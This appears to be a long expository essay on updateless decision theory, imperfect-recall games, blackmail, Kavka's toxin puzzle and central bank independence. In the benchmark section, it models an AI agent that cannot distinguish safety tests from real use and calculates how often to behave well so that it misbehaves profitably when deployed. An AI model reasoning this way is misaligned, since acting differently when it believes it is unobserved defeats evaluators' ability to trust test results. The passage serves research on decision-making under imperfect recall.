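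Soto thinks this matters most when agents deal with each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can be forced to swerve by one who has visibly committed to driving straight. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about the other, and even to avoid thinking about what the other might do. If both commit, they crash. Updateless agents with different priors can get into this situation even though each chose the policy that looked best to it at the start.

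Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this misdescribes updatelessness. He says an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted in that situation. Soto agrees that the agent has no reason to avoid learning and restates the problem as whether its action should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets the agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones. No rule for where to draw the line works for every prior, so the agent still depends on its earliest beliefs.

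Soto doubts that greater intelligence would be enough for agents to coordinate, though it might help. An agent that becomes more capable finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents may get better at both cooperating with and exploiting one another.

A participant in the same discussion suggests that an agent should update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay after a coin toss, refuse once it had computed an even digit of pi, and never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answers that the distinction between mathematical and empirical knowledge is not sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. The participant is willing to lose some value in cases with mathematical coins, and for a single agent accepting this loss seems reasonable. But the programmer and the program would still disagree, because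 the AI that cannot compute the digit would prefer to write a program that pays.

### Letting the prior change

An agent may discover that its prior was incomplete as well as inaccurate. Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two responses in *Open-minded updatelessness*, which predates Soto's post. A "closed-minded" agent keeps its original policy. An "open-minded" agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and switches to the best policy under that prior.

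Their example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if it drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will drive on regardless. Driving on regardless gets her 0, and swerving when the predictor drives on gets her −1, so she decides never to swerve. After the predictor drives on, it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and drive on whatever they foresee.

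If Alice is closed-minded, she drives on and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability, $p$, she should have given to a crazy predictor from the start. Under this new prior, never swerving is worth $-10p$ and swerving is still worth −1, so she swerves if $p$ is above 1/10. She remains updateless in that she does not update on having seen the predictor drive on. If she decides that $p$ should have been 5 per cent, never swerving is worth −0.5, so she drives on. She does this even though a normal predictor would have swerved, which by her own reasoning means that she is facing a crazy one and is certain to crash. Open-mindedness therefore protects her only from possibilities she had overlooked, and she can still crash because of one she considered and thought unlikely.

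It also gives other agents a way to exploit her. If a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can drive on to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they would rather accept the exploitation. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, they respond to a reader who thought that any way of revoking a commitment must give up value. They argue that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, because the new course is the best one according to the prior it now thinks it should have had. This will not persuade a reader who trusts the old prior, though Alice and anyone advising her no longer trust it by then.

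According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* by one of the proposal's originators, an agent could also revise its prior after philosophical reflection on how to set priors. Demski defends this wider version with an example about designing an AI. Suppose the designers want the AI to act on humanity's prior and have narrowed this down to two candidates. They cannot tell which is right, but the AI will be able to find out. If the AI were updateless about this question, it would keep giving each candidate half the weight, which could be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The designers would surely want it to update on this, even if they wanted it to pay after a lost coin toss. Demski thinks people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

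Demski also considers "Eventual Learning", a rule under which an agent follows UDT but gradually adds its older observations to its prior. Suppose the agent always uses its beliefs from ten weeks earlier as its prior. If the predictor asks for payment every week over the same toss, the agent pays ten times and then stops, because by the eleventh visit its prior includes the fact that the coin landed tails. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because its prior never includes the latest result.

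Demski has an imaginary Bayesian raise the main objection to this rule. UDT departs from the best response to the current situation only when its prior provides a reason, and Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason once enough time has passed. An agent that expected to do this would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unmodified either, and that an agent with a broad prior can recognise, as people can, that the prior contains a lot of nonsense. He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He leaves open whether a prior could be broad enough to learn from yet free of Lizard Worlds, so that an agent could follow UDT exactly and still learn which problem it faces.

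## Programs that choose well at every input and still miss the best policy

In counterfactual mugging, the running program prefers to abandon the best policy. Conversely, a program may follow an inferior policy, evaluate each of its choices correctly, and find no reason to change any of them.

Suppose a program chooses L or R at each of two stages and has no memory of its first choice when it makes the second. It gets 2 if it chooses R both times, 1 if it chooses L both times, and 0 if the choices differ. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem with this structure. A programmer who compares the four policies writes R for both stages.

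Now suppose the program's policy is to choose L at both stages. At the first stage, it expects to choose L later, so L is worth 1 and R is worth 0. At the second stage, it can't remember its first choice, but it knows its policy and infers that it chose L, so the values are the same. The program passes both checks but earns only half of what it could.

A little doubt about its choice at the other stage isn't enough to make the program switch to R. If it chooses R with probability $p$ at the first stage and $q$ at the second, its expected payoff is $2pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, so R is the better choice at one stage only if the probability of R at the other is above 1/3. If both probabilities are exactly 1/3, the program is indifferent at both stages, so this policy also passes the checks, though its expected payoff is only 2/3.

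Under perfect recall, a policy is optimal if, at every information set, changing only the action there would not raise the expected payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. If the program remembered its first choice, the second stage would have two possible inputs, "I chose L" and "I chose R". After R, choosing R is worth 2 and choosing L is worth nothing, so L fails the check at that input. With R chosen after R, R is also the better choice at the first stage. The checks have to cover inputs that the current policy never produces, because a program that starts with L never observes "I chose R". If the program forgets its first choice, it receives the same input in both cases, so the separate check after R, which would have exposed the mistake, is no longer possible.

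Time consistency is a stricter test because it lets the program revise all its remaining steps together. At the first stage, the program would then replace L and L with R and R. But Piccione and Rubinstein show that an inferior policy can pass even this test when an agent forgets. In a case built like theirs, a coin decides whether a program sees a red light and then a blue one, or the reverse. At each light it can stop or go on, but it doesn't remember whether it has already seen the other. Its payoff is 3 for stopping at the first light, 0 for stopping at the second, and 2 for never stopping. The best policy is to stop at either colour, which always yields 3. However, a program whose policy is never to stop believes, on seeing a light, that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. It therefore calculates the expected payoff of switching to the best policy as ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5,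 so it keeps going and gets 2. Its belief is accurate only because its policy takes it past the first light.

Whether this is a failure of rationality depends on what the agent controls. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) assume that a player can reconsider only the immediate action, and show that every finite game then has an equilibrium. They think the assumption suits Isbell's organisation, whose agents share a goal but cannot communicate. If head office has told two branches to use L, a branch acting alone does well to obey. They acknowledge that some players have more control over later actions, and mention a game in which their approach allows an equilibrium that seems unrealistic. A programmer has this extra control because they write both instructions.

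### Choosing an output and choosing a mapping

A similar coordination problem led Dai to revise updateless decision theory. An agent learns that someone has just copied it and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

The original theory, now called UDT1, chooses an output for the input it has received. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, the value of giving output $Y$ to input $X$ is

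$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E),$$

where $E$ is a complete history of all the worlds under consideration and $U$ is its utility. $M$ is the program's "mathematical intuition", the probability it assigns to that history on the supposition that it returns $Y$ when given $X$.

A copy that receives the number 1 therefore has to work out what its own answer implies about the other copy's answer. If the answers always match, because the same code produces both, then A and B are both worth nothing. If the answers always differ, then A and B are both worth $10, and the copy may as well choose A. But the copy that receives the number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

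UDT 1.1 puts the input aside at first. It evaluates every mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs,

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

and picks the best one. Only then does it look up what that mapping prescribes for the input it has received. Here there are four mappings, and two of them win: A for 1 and B for 2, or B for 1 and A for 2. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie by the same rule, such as alphabetical order, so they settle on the same mapping. One then answers A and the other B. The same method would have chosen R at both stages in the earlier example.

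UDT1 could also win if its mathematical intuition implied that the copy with the number 2 answers B whatever the first copy does. But a programmer who supplied that intuition would already have picked a mapping. UDT1.1 relies on the copies having the same code and goals. Two agents with different tie-breaking rules could each choose a mapping that would win if both followed it, and still both answer A.

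Comparing whole mappings also means we can't use the clinic's shortcut of choosing for each input separately. In the worst case, improving a mapping one output at a time doesn't work. Suppose a predictor pays only if the program would give one particular combination of twenty answers. If two or more answers are wrong, correcting any single one gains nothing, so considering each answer separately gives no reason to change it.

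### Stable policies and the slope of a curve

The absent-minded driver shows in general which policies a program will leave alone. Suppose his payoffs are now 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the road. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

$$EU(p)=(1-p)\cdot 1+p(1-p)\cdot 0+p^2\cdot 2=1-p+2p^2.$$

The driver should always continue, which is worth 2. But suppose his policy is to always exit. When he sees an exit, he knows it is the first, and he expects to leave at the second if he gets there. Continuing is therefore worth 0 and exiting is worth 1, so he exits.

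The curve's slope is $4p-1$, which is negative at $p=0$. A small increase in $p$ would therefore make him worse off, and he cannot reduce $p$ any further. He would have to raise $p$ above ½ to do better than 1.

The check at the exit and the slope agree because they measure the same thing. If the driver raises $p$ by one in a thousand, he occasionally continues where he would have exited, but he does so at both exits on one trip about a thousand times less often. So the slope adds up the effects of changing his action at one exit while leaving the other alone, with each effect weighted by how often he reaches that exit. A CDT driver who uses thirding makes the same calculation, except that he divides by the average number of exits he reaches per trip, which is positive and so can't change which action looks better.

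A policy is stable in this sense if no slope leads upwards from it, except slopes that would take a probability below 0 or above 1. Such policies are called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. With several inputs, expected utility is a polynomial in all the action probabilities, and the same condition applies to each probability. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that the stable policies under CDT with thirding are exactly the KKT points of this polynomial. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (SIA is an assumption that yields thirding) reaches the corresponding conclusion that, in a related class of problems, the local condition is necessary but not sufficient for a globally best policy.

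The best policies are always stable, but so are those at lower peaks in payoff and at some points that aren't peaks. For example, the driver's payoff curve is level at $p=1/4$, where he earns 0.875, the least he can earn with any policy. He is indifferent there between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to deviate from the policy.

EDT does better in this driving problem. Tewolde and colleagues pair it with halving and let the agent assume that whatever it chooses now, it chooses every time it receives the same input. The driver can then compare values along the whole curve and see that continuing is worth 2. When a problem has only one input, every policy that is stable under this form of EDT is optimal.

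With more than one input, a program that chooses well at every input may still miss the best policy, because it makes each choice with its actions at the other inputs held fixed. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a program can choose L, C or R on one input, which may arrive twice, and X or Y on another. Its expected payoff is $5lrx+ry$, where each lowercase letter is the probability of the corresponding action. To get the 5, the program must choose L the first time it receives the first input, R the second time, and then X on the other input.

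| Policy | Expected payoff | Stable under CDT with thirding | Stable under EDT with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, and X | 0 | Yes | No |
| R, and Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, and X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A CDT program that always chooses C stays there because changing one choice never earns the 5. An EDT program changes its choice at both arrivals of the input together, so it moves to an even mixture of L and R. But EDT doesn't help if the program starts with R on one input and Y on the other. Each answer is the best one given the other, so the program would have to change both at once to reach 1.25.

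When no input can arrive twice, the two kinds of stability coincide, so choosing L at both stages is stable under EDT too. An evidential decision theorist could reply that choosing R at the first stage is evidence that one will choose R at the second, since similar reasoning produces both choices. The definition used by Tewolde and colleagues doesn't count a choice on one input as evidence about the choice on a different input. Even if it did, the strength of the evidence would depend on how alike the two inputs are, while the programmer can write R for both however alike they are.

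### What it costs to find the best policy

A programmer could avoid these traps by finding the best policy, but this can require enormous computation. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected payoff. A method that always decided this quickly could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved an early result of this kind in 1992.

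One of the proofs uses a logic puzzle made of clauses, each involving three true-or-false variables. A solution gives the variables values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes an input, to which the program answers "true" or "false". A clause is picked at random, and the program receives its three variables one after another. The program gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. It cannot remember which clause was picked, so it must give a variable the same answer in every clause where it appears. A policy can therefore have an expected payoff of 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. No input arrives twice in a run, so ordinary forgetting is enough to make finding the best policy hard. The problem is also NP-hard with a single input that can arrive more than once.

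A program can find the best policy in polynomial time if it has perfect recall or A-loss recall, the milder kind of forgetting that preserves the link between planning and acting.

Stable policies under CDT are easier to find, at least approximately, because an algorithm can start from any policy and improve it by gradient ascent. The time this takes grows polynomially as the required precision increases, although extremely fine precision is believed to be hard to reach. Finding a policy that is stable under EDT is harder, because with a single input it means finding the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this difference is a reason to prefer CDT stability for some purposes. It is a reason to use CDT stability when searching for policies, but a policy that is easy to find isn't necessarily good.

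### How far the algorithms get

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the practical difficulty with a benchmark of 61 problems. Some are random decision trees. Others resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every missed shot, as a medical program might have to delete its records of unsuitable donors.

The remaining problems involve an AI agent that cannot tell a safety test from real use. In a simple one, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well. Before real use, the testers simulate it with probability 4/5, and after a first simulation they run a second with the same probability. If the agent misbehaves in a simulation, it gets nothing. If it behaves well with probability $g$ each time, its expected payoff is $(10-9g)(0.2+0.16g+0.64g^2)$. By its own standard, the agent does best to behave well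 about 55 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of about 2.43. Always misbehaving yields only 2, but it is stable because behaving well just once would lower the expected payoff. The agent would expect to fail the next test if there was one, so behaving well once would be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8.

The benchmark compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, with gradient-based methods. Gradient descent changes the action probabilities in small steps, in the direction that improves the payoff, and AMSGrad also adapts the size of those steps. Regret matching has no step size to tune. It keeps a score for each action at each input, showing how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive scores. The following results are for gradient descent, AMSGrad and RM+, a version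 of regret matching that resets negative scores to zero. Most runs had a four-hour limit.

| Method | Problems on which it finished, of 61 | Problems on which it matched the highest payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi finishes only when it has proved that a policy is the best, while the other methods need only reach a policy that is stable to within a small tolerance. Gurobi no longer finished once trees reached about 100,000 nodes on the simulation problems and 20,000 on the rest. RM+ finished on a random tree with 23 million nodes in 23 minutes, but no method finished within twelve hours on the largest Battleship-like problem, which has 18 million nodes.

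The slope-following methods often, but not always, found the best policy when Gurobi could confirm it. On one random tree with about 12,200 nodes, gradient descent stopped at a policy worth 0.97, while the best policy is worth 1.00. On another tree with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time after finding a policy worth 0.69, and the other methods typically ended at 0.65 or less. Those that finished had found policies that a CDT program would not deviate from, even though a better one was known.

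A programmer who follows slopes can therefore get stuck in the same places as the program. She may stop at L for both stages, and the program's own checks will then not correct her. But she can work out the value of a complete policy with fairly little computation, so she can start the search from many different points and keep the best result. A program that checks only its present choice never compares L at both stages with R at both stages.

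Restarting the search from many random points may still not find the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of problems on which both gradient descent and regret matching can end arbitrarily far below the best policy. In one of these problems, the best policy is worth about 98, but about 95 per cent of random starting points lead to a policy worth 0.01. In others, that share is as close to 100 per cent as one likes, so any fixed number of attempts will almost certainly miss the best policy in some of them.

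## Blackmail, the toxin puzzle and inflation: plans that are costly to carry out

A victim of blackmail may know which policy is best and still have reason to depart from it, unlike the program that settled on L at both stages. Suppose the victim would lose 100 if a secret were exposed and 10 by paying for silence, and the blackmailer exposes anyone who refuses. The only benefit of refusing is that blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect them to refuse.

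Let $r$ be the chance that a blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse, and $p$ the chance that she threatens someone who would pay. A policy of refusing loses $100r$ on average and a policy of paying loses $10p$, so refusing is better when $r$ is less than a tenth of $p$. If she threatens exactly the people who she predicts will pay, the better policy depends on how often her predictions are wrong.

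| Forecasts that are wrong | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | Refuse |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | Refuse |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | Pay |

The two policies cost the same if she is wrong one time in eleven, or about 9 per cent of the time.

Once the threat has arrived, the blackmailer's error rate no longer matters to the victim, because paying costs 10 and refusing costs 100. CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since the answer neither causes the threat nor gives evidence about whether it will come. If the blackmailer's forecasts are wrong 5 per cent of the time, a programmer who writes the rule before the forecast prefers "refuse", while the program that receives the threat prefers "pay". The rule changes how often the threat arrives, whereas in the clinic it had no effect on the chance of a positive test. A blackmailer who foresees that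 the program will decide after the threat arrives expects it to pay, so the program loses 9.5 on average instead of the 5 it would lose under a rule of refusing.

Schwarz discusses a harsher case in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people react, but not infallible, so even a committed refuser might receive a threat. The victim is also certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone else. FDT recommends refusing because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, because it is too late to avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

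The tiny payment makes his verdict persuasive, but it also changes which policy is best. If ruin means losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, the programmer would write "pay" too. The intuition that one should hand over the dollar may therefore come partly from doubt that anyone could predict so accurately.

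Schwarz also questions whether people who refuse blackmail do better. Among people who have been threatened, those who pay do far better, although people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. He agrees that the lifetime comparison matters, and says that it amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. But the answer depends on the agent's environment, since somebody might deliberately offer bad options to agents that follow FDT.

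He also has a more technical complaint. The benefit of refusing comes from situations where no threat is made, when the agent has nothing to refuse. If we judge an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, this benefit can't count in favour of refusing. The programmer avoids the problem because she evaluates a rule, and an agent can follow the rule "refuse if threatened" without ever being threatened.

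### The toxin puzzle

If a blackmailer never errs, a policy of refusing does the victim no harm, because the victim never has to carry it out. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a plan that harms the planner precisely when it succeeds. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she may keep it even if she then changes her mind and doesn't drink.

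Suppose she would accept $10,000 for a day of such illness. Intending to drink and then drinking would leave her $990,000 better off than not intending to drink. By tomorrow afternoon, the money is either in her account or not, and drinking would make her $10,000 worse off either way. So she will prefer not to drink, and she already knows this tonight.

The victim of blackmail can adopt a policy of refusing and abandon it when the threat arrives, but the woman's later preference not to drink stops her from even forming the plan to drink. If she plans to have the intention at midnight and drop it in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink and, at most, Kavka says, intends to intend.

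His explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons that have to come from the act or its consequences. The prize gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she can't form the intention. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, she could issue one at midnight. People can't intend something just because the intention would be useful, and the same is true of belief.

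It is less clear whether this limit applies to all agents or only to rational ones. If it applies only to rational agents, a sufficiently confused person could win the million. Most commentators have asked which intentions would be rational, but Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, thinks the puzzle also raises hard questions about intending itself. Kavka allows that forming the intention might be very difficult rather than impossible. Defenders of "resolute choice", who hold that having adopted a plan can be a reason to carry it out, think a rational person could win the money and then drink the toxin.

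A programmer can form the plan more easily, because neither she nor her program needs a reason to drink the toxin when tomorrow afternoon comes. Suppose the scanner reads code. If she writes a program that drinks in the afternoon without reconsidering, it gets the million and becomes ill. If she writes one that works out the best action that afternoon, the scanner detects that it won't drink, and the billionaire keeps his money.

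Kavka's contract forbids the devices that would give a person the same power. She may not make a promise that nobody will release her from, sign away her assets to her least favourite political party unless she drinks the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Nor may she have a hypnotist implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts. She might also hope for evidence that drinking is correlated with winning, but Kavka makes her the first person to get the offer, or stipulates that past winners drank less often than past losers.

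Kavka had earlier discussed the same conflict in nuclear deterrence, where the intention is to retaliate only if attacked, so nobody has to retaliate if deterrence succeeds. In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, a person who wins the money by intending to drink the toxin still expects to drink it.

### Why a well-meaning central bank inflates

Central banks face a choice like this every year. People sign wage contracts and buy government bonds based on the inflation they expect. If inflation is then higher, unemployment falls for a while and the government's debt shrinks in real terms. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that an extra 1 per cent of surprise inflation in 1981 would have reduced the real value of American public debt by about $10 billion.

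Their model sets this benefit against the cost of inflation itself. Writing $\pi$ for inflation and $\pi^e$ for the inflation that people expected, and choosing convenient numbers for its two constants, society's loss in a given year is

$$L=\tfrac12\pi^2-4(\pi-\pi^e).$$

The first term grows faster as inflation rises, and the second is the benefit of surprise. The bank acts after people have formed their expectations, so it takes $\pi^e$ as given. The slope of the loss is then $\pi-4$, so the loss is lowest at inflation of 4, whatever people expected.

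| | Bank sets 0 | Bank sets 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People expected 0 | 0 | −8 |
| People expected 4 | 16 | 8 |

Setting inflation at 4 instead of 0 lowers the loss by 8 in both rows. The public can make the same calculation, so it expects 4 and the bank gains nothing from surprise. Society ends up with inflation of 4 and a loss of 8. If something had held the bank to zero inflation and the public had known it, the public would have expected zero and the loss would have been zero. The bank's choice is like the one in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the predictor has done, and the public's expectation corresponds to the predictor's forecast.

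The bank in this model wants exactly what the public wants. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that such a problem could arise in a society of identical households. The result goes back to Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, who also deny that short-sightedness causes the problem. Their policymaker considers all the future effects of each decision and leaves out only the decision's effect on what people did earlier, when they were trying to foresee it.

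Two periods are enough to show the omission. Let the government act in each period, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ as its actions, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what people decide to do. Everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare $S$, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on $g_2$ as well as on $g_1$. A government that chooses $g_2$ when the second period arrives treats $x_1$ as settled and picks the point where

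$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial g_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial g_2}=0.$$

The best plan made at the start satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial g_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial g_2}+\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial g_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

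The extra term is the effect of the later action on the earlier decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on welfare. The two conditions agree only if this term is zero, either because people's earlier decision doesn't respond to what they foresee or because changing it wouldn't affect welfare.

Kydland and Prescott give two everyday examples. It may be best if nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Similarly, once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it without a patent. Few people propose setting patent policy that way, because inventors would foresee it. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, which is a question about rules.

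This matters even if the public forecasts imperfectly. Suppose expected inflation is only a fraction $k$ of the inflation that the bank's policy brings. A policy of inflation $\pi$ then has a loss of $\tfrac12\pi^2-4(1-k)\pi$, which is lowest at $\pi=4(1-k)$. The best policy is zero inflation with perfect forecasts ($k=1$) and 2 with $k=\tfrac12$. It is 4, the rate the bank would choose anyway, only if expectations do not respond to the policy at all.

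### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Governments have mostly responded by handing monetary policy to central banks that politicians cannot easily instruct. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) count 348 legal reforms that made central banks more independent and 95 that made them less so, across 155 countries between 1972 and 2023.

The first studies of whether this works compared countries. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) reports that many of them found lower inflation where the central bank was more independent, but others that controlled for more national characteristics did not. These comparisons are hard to interpret because countries often reform their central banks after a period of high inflation, and sound political institutions may encourage both independence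 and stable prices.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues instead follow countries over time, scoring each country's central bank law from 0 to 1 and comparing inflation before and after the score changes. They control for inflation in the previous four years, fixed differences between countries, and events that affect all countries in a given year. They estimate that raising the score from 0.25 to 0.75 eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.2 in developing ones. Over a third of that effect appears within a year, but the full effect takes about ten years because inflation in one year influences inflation in the next.

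These estimates assume that countries which reformed were not already heading for lower inflation for reasons the controls miss. To reduce this risk, the study also uses a country's earlier score, its neighbours' laws and whether it recently took part in an International Monetary Fund programme to predict independence, and finds similar effects. This helps, but the programme may itself lower inflation in other ways, such as through cuts in government borrowing.

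Baumann and colleagues reach a much less favourable result. They used a causal diagram of what determines inflation to choose their control variables, then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened in 60 countries under different laws. In the raw data, inflation fell by 2.3 points between 2000 and 2010 in countries whose central banks had been independent throughout 1998–2008, and by 1.0 point in countries where they had not. But they estimated that eleven years of independence raised inflation in 2010 by only 0.01 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.50, and that making banks independent only after years of high inflation or deflation lowered it by 0.07 points.

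An effect of 3.7 points is well outside that interval, but the studies measure slightly different things. Baumann and colleagues treat a bank as either independent or not, and they study a calm period, when median inflation was about 4 per cent. They also had to leave out many countries with wars or weak institutions, where a reform might have had a larger effect. Their interval still includes a fall of more than a point, and one of their alternative methods gives a fall of 0.44 points. The evidence for a sizeable long-run effect is stronger for countries that started with high inflation than for stable countries since the late 1990s.

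Other studies look at the steps by which independence is supposed to work. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, find that reforms reduce money growth in excess of output growth. The full effect again comes after ten years, and it is larger in countries that never reversed earlier reforms. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports a European Central Bank blog's estimate that an average-sized reform raises credibility by 6 per cent after ten years. But the blog measured credibility by how closely inflation matched the official target, and inflation can hit a target for reasons unrelated to what people believe about the bank.

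Expectations matter most to the theory, and Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examine them directly in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a study of 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Actual and expected inflation were both higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons. Long-term expectations rose only when the political appointee was also unorthodox. That fits the idea that people forecast what a particular decision maker will do. It doesn't establish the cause, since a government that picks such a governor may be pursuing other inflationary policies.

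### What commitment costs when the forecast is wrong

Central bank independence is one of several ways to make a later action match an earlier plan. They all work by changing what other people expect, and they lead to larger losses when those expectations are wrong. For example, someone who puts all his money in a trust so that he can't pay a blackmailer loses 100 instead of 10 each time a blackmailer wrongly expects him to pay.

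The inflation model has a similar threshold. If a law holds the bank to zero inflation while people expect $\pi^e$, the loss is $4\pi^e$. Without the law, the loss is 8, so the law helps in a given year only if it lowers expected inflation from 4 to below 2. If nobody believes the law, expected inflation stays at 4 and the loss is 16. Since people may take years to believe in a reform, the loss in the first years could be higher than it would be without the law.

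An exception is to remove the other party's option. If officials enforce a ban on building in the flood plain, it works even if people believe that the government would build dams for them. If the government only announces that it will never build dams, people who don't believe it will build houses there, and the government must then either let the houses flood or break its word.

Removing an option also makes it unavailable in an emergency. Suppose surprise inflation has no benefit in four years out of five, but in the fifth, perhaps because of a war, each point of it is worth 20. The average benefit per point is still 4, and people form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be. Barro and Gordon's formulas give the following average losses to society under four arrangements.

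| Arrangement | Benefit always 4 | Benefit usually 0, sometimes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank chooses afresh each year | 8 | −24 |
| A law requires zero inflation every year | 0 | 0 |
| A banker who minds inflation four times as much chooses each year | 0.5 | −13.5 |
| The bank pays a fine of 4 per point of inflation | 0 | −32 |

When emergencies are this large, the rigid law is the worst arrangement, much worse than choosing afresh. The best policy sets inflation at 16 in an emergency and at −4 in an ordinary year, so people expect zero on average. Falling prices cause society a loss of 8 in each ordinary year, and once such a year arrives, the bank would rather set inflation at zero. Barro and Gordon say the policymaker "bites the bullet" in ordinary years to keep expectations low for the years when surprise inflation is most valuable. A good commitment therefore has to specify inflation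 for both kinds of year, just as a policy specifies an action for every input.

A fine can achieve this because it leaves the bank free to weigh each year's benefits. The fine in the table is a charge on inflation and a bonus for deflation, which makes the bank's preferences each year match the best plan. But if a government collects the fine and would gain from surprise inflation in the same way, it has a reason to waive the fine afterwards, so the problem may only move from the bank to the government.

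Staking too small a penalty can also backfire. Suppose the victim of blackmail signs a contract to forfeit 50 to a stranger if he ever pays. Paying then costs him 60 and refusing still costs 100, so he pays and is worse off than if he had signed nothing. Refusing becomes the better choice only if he stakes more than 90. Even then, the contract helps only if blackmailers know about it. A blackmailer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time and hasn't heard of the contract still takes him for someone who pays, so she threatens him 95 per cent of the time. He then refuses and loses 95 on average, compared with 9.5 if he had been free to pay.

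The table's example of delegation is a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, an idea Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985. When the benefit is always 4, this banker sets inflation at 1 and the loss is only 0.5. In an emergency, the banker sets inflation at 5, while under the best plan it would be 16. If people expect the government to replace the banker with someone more pliable, they may keep expecting inflation of 4. The loss is then 12.5, more than it would be without delegation.

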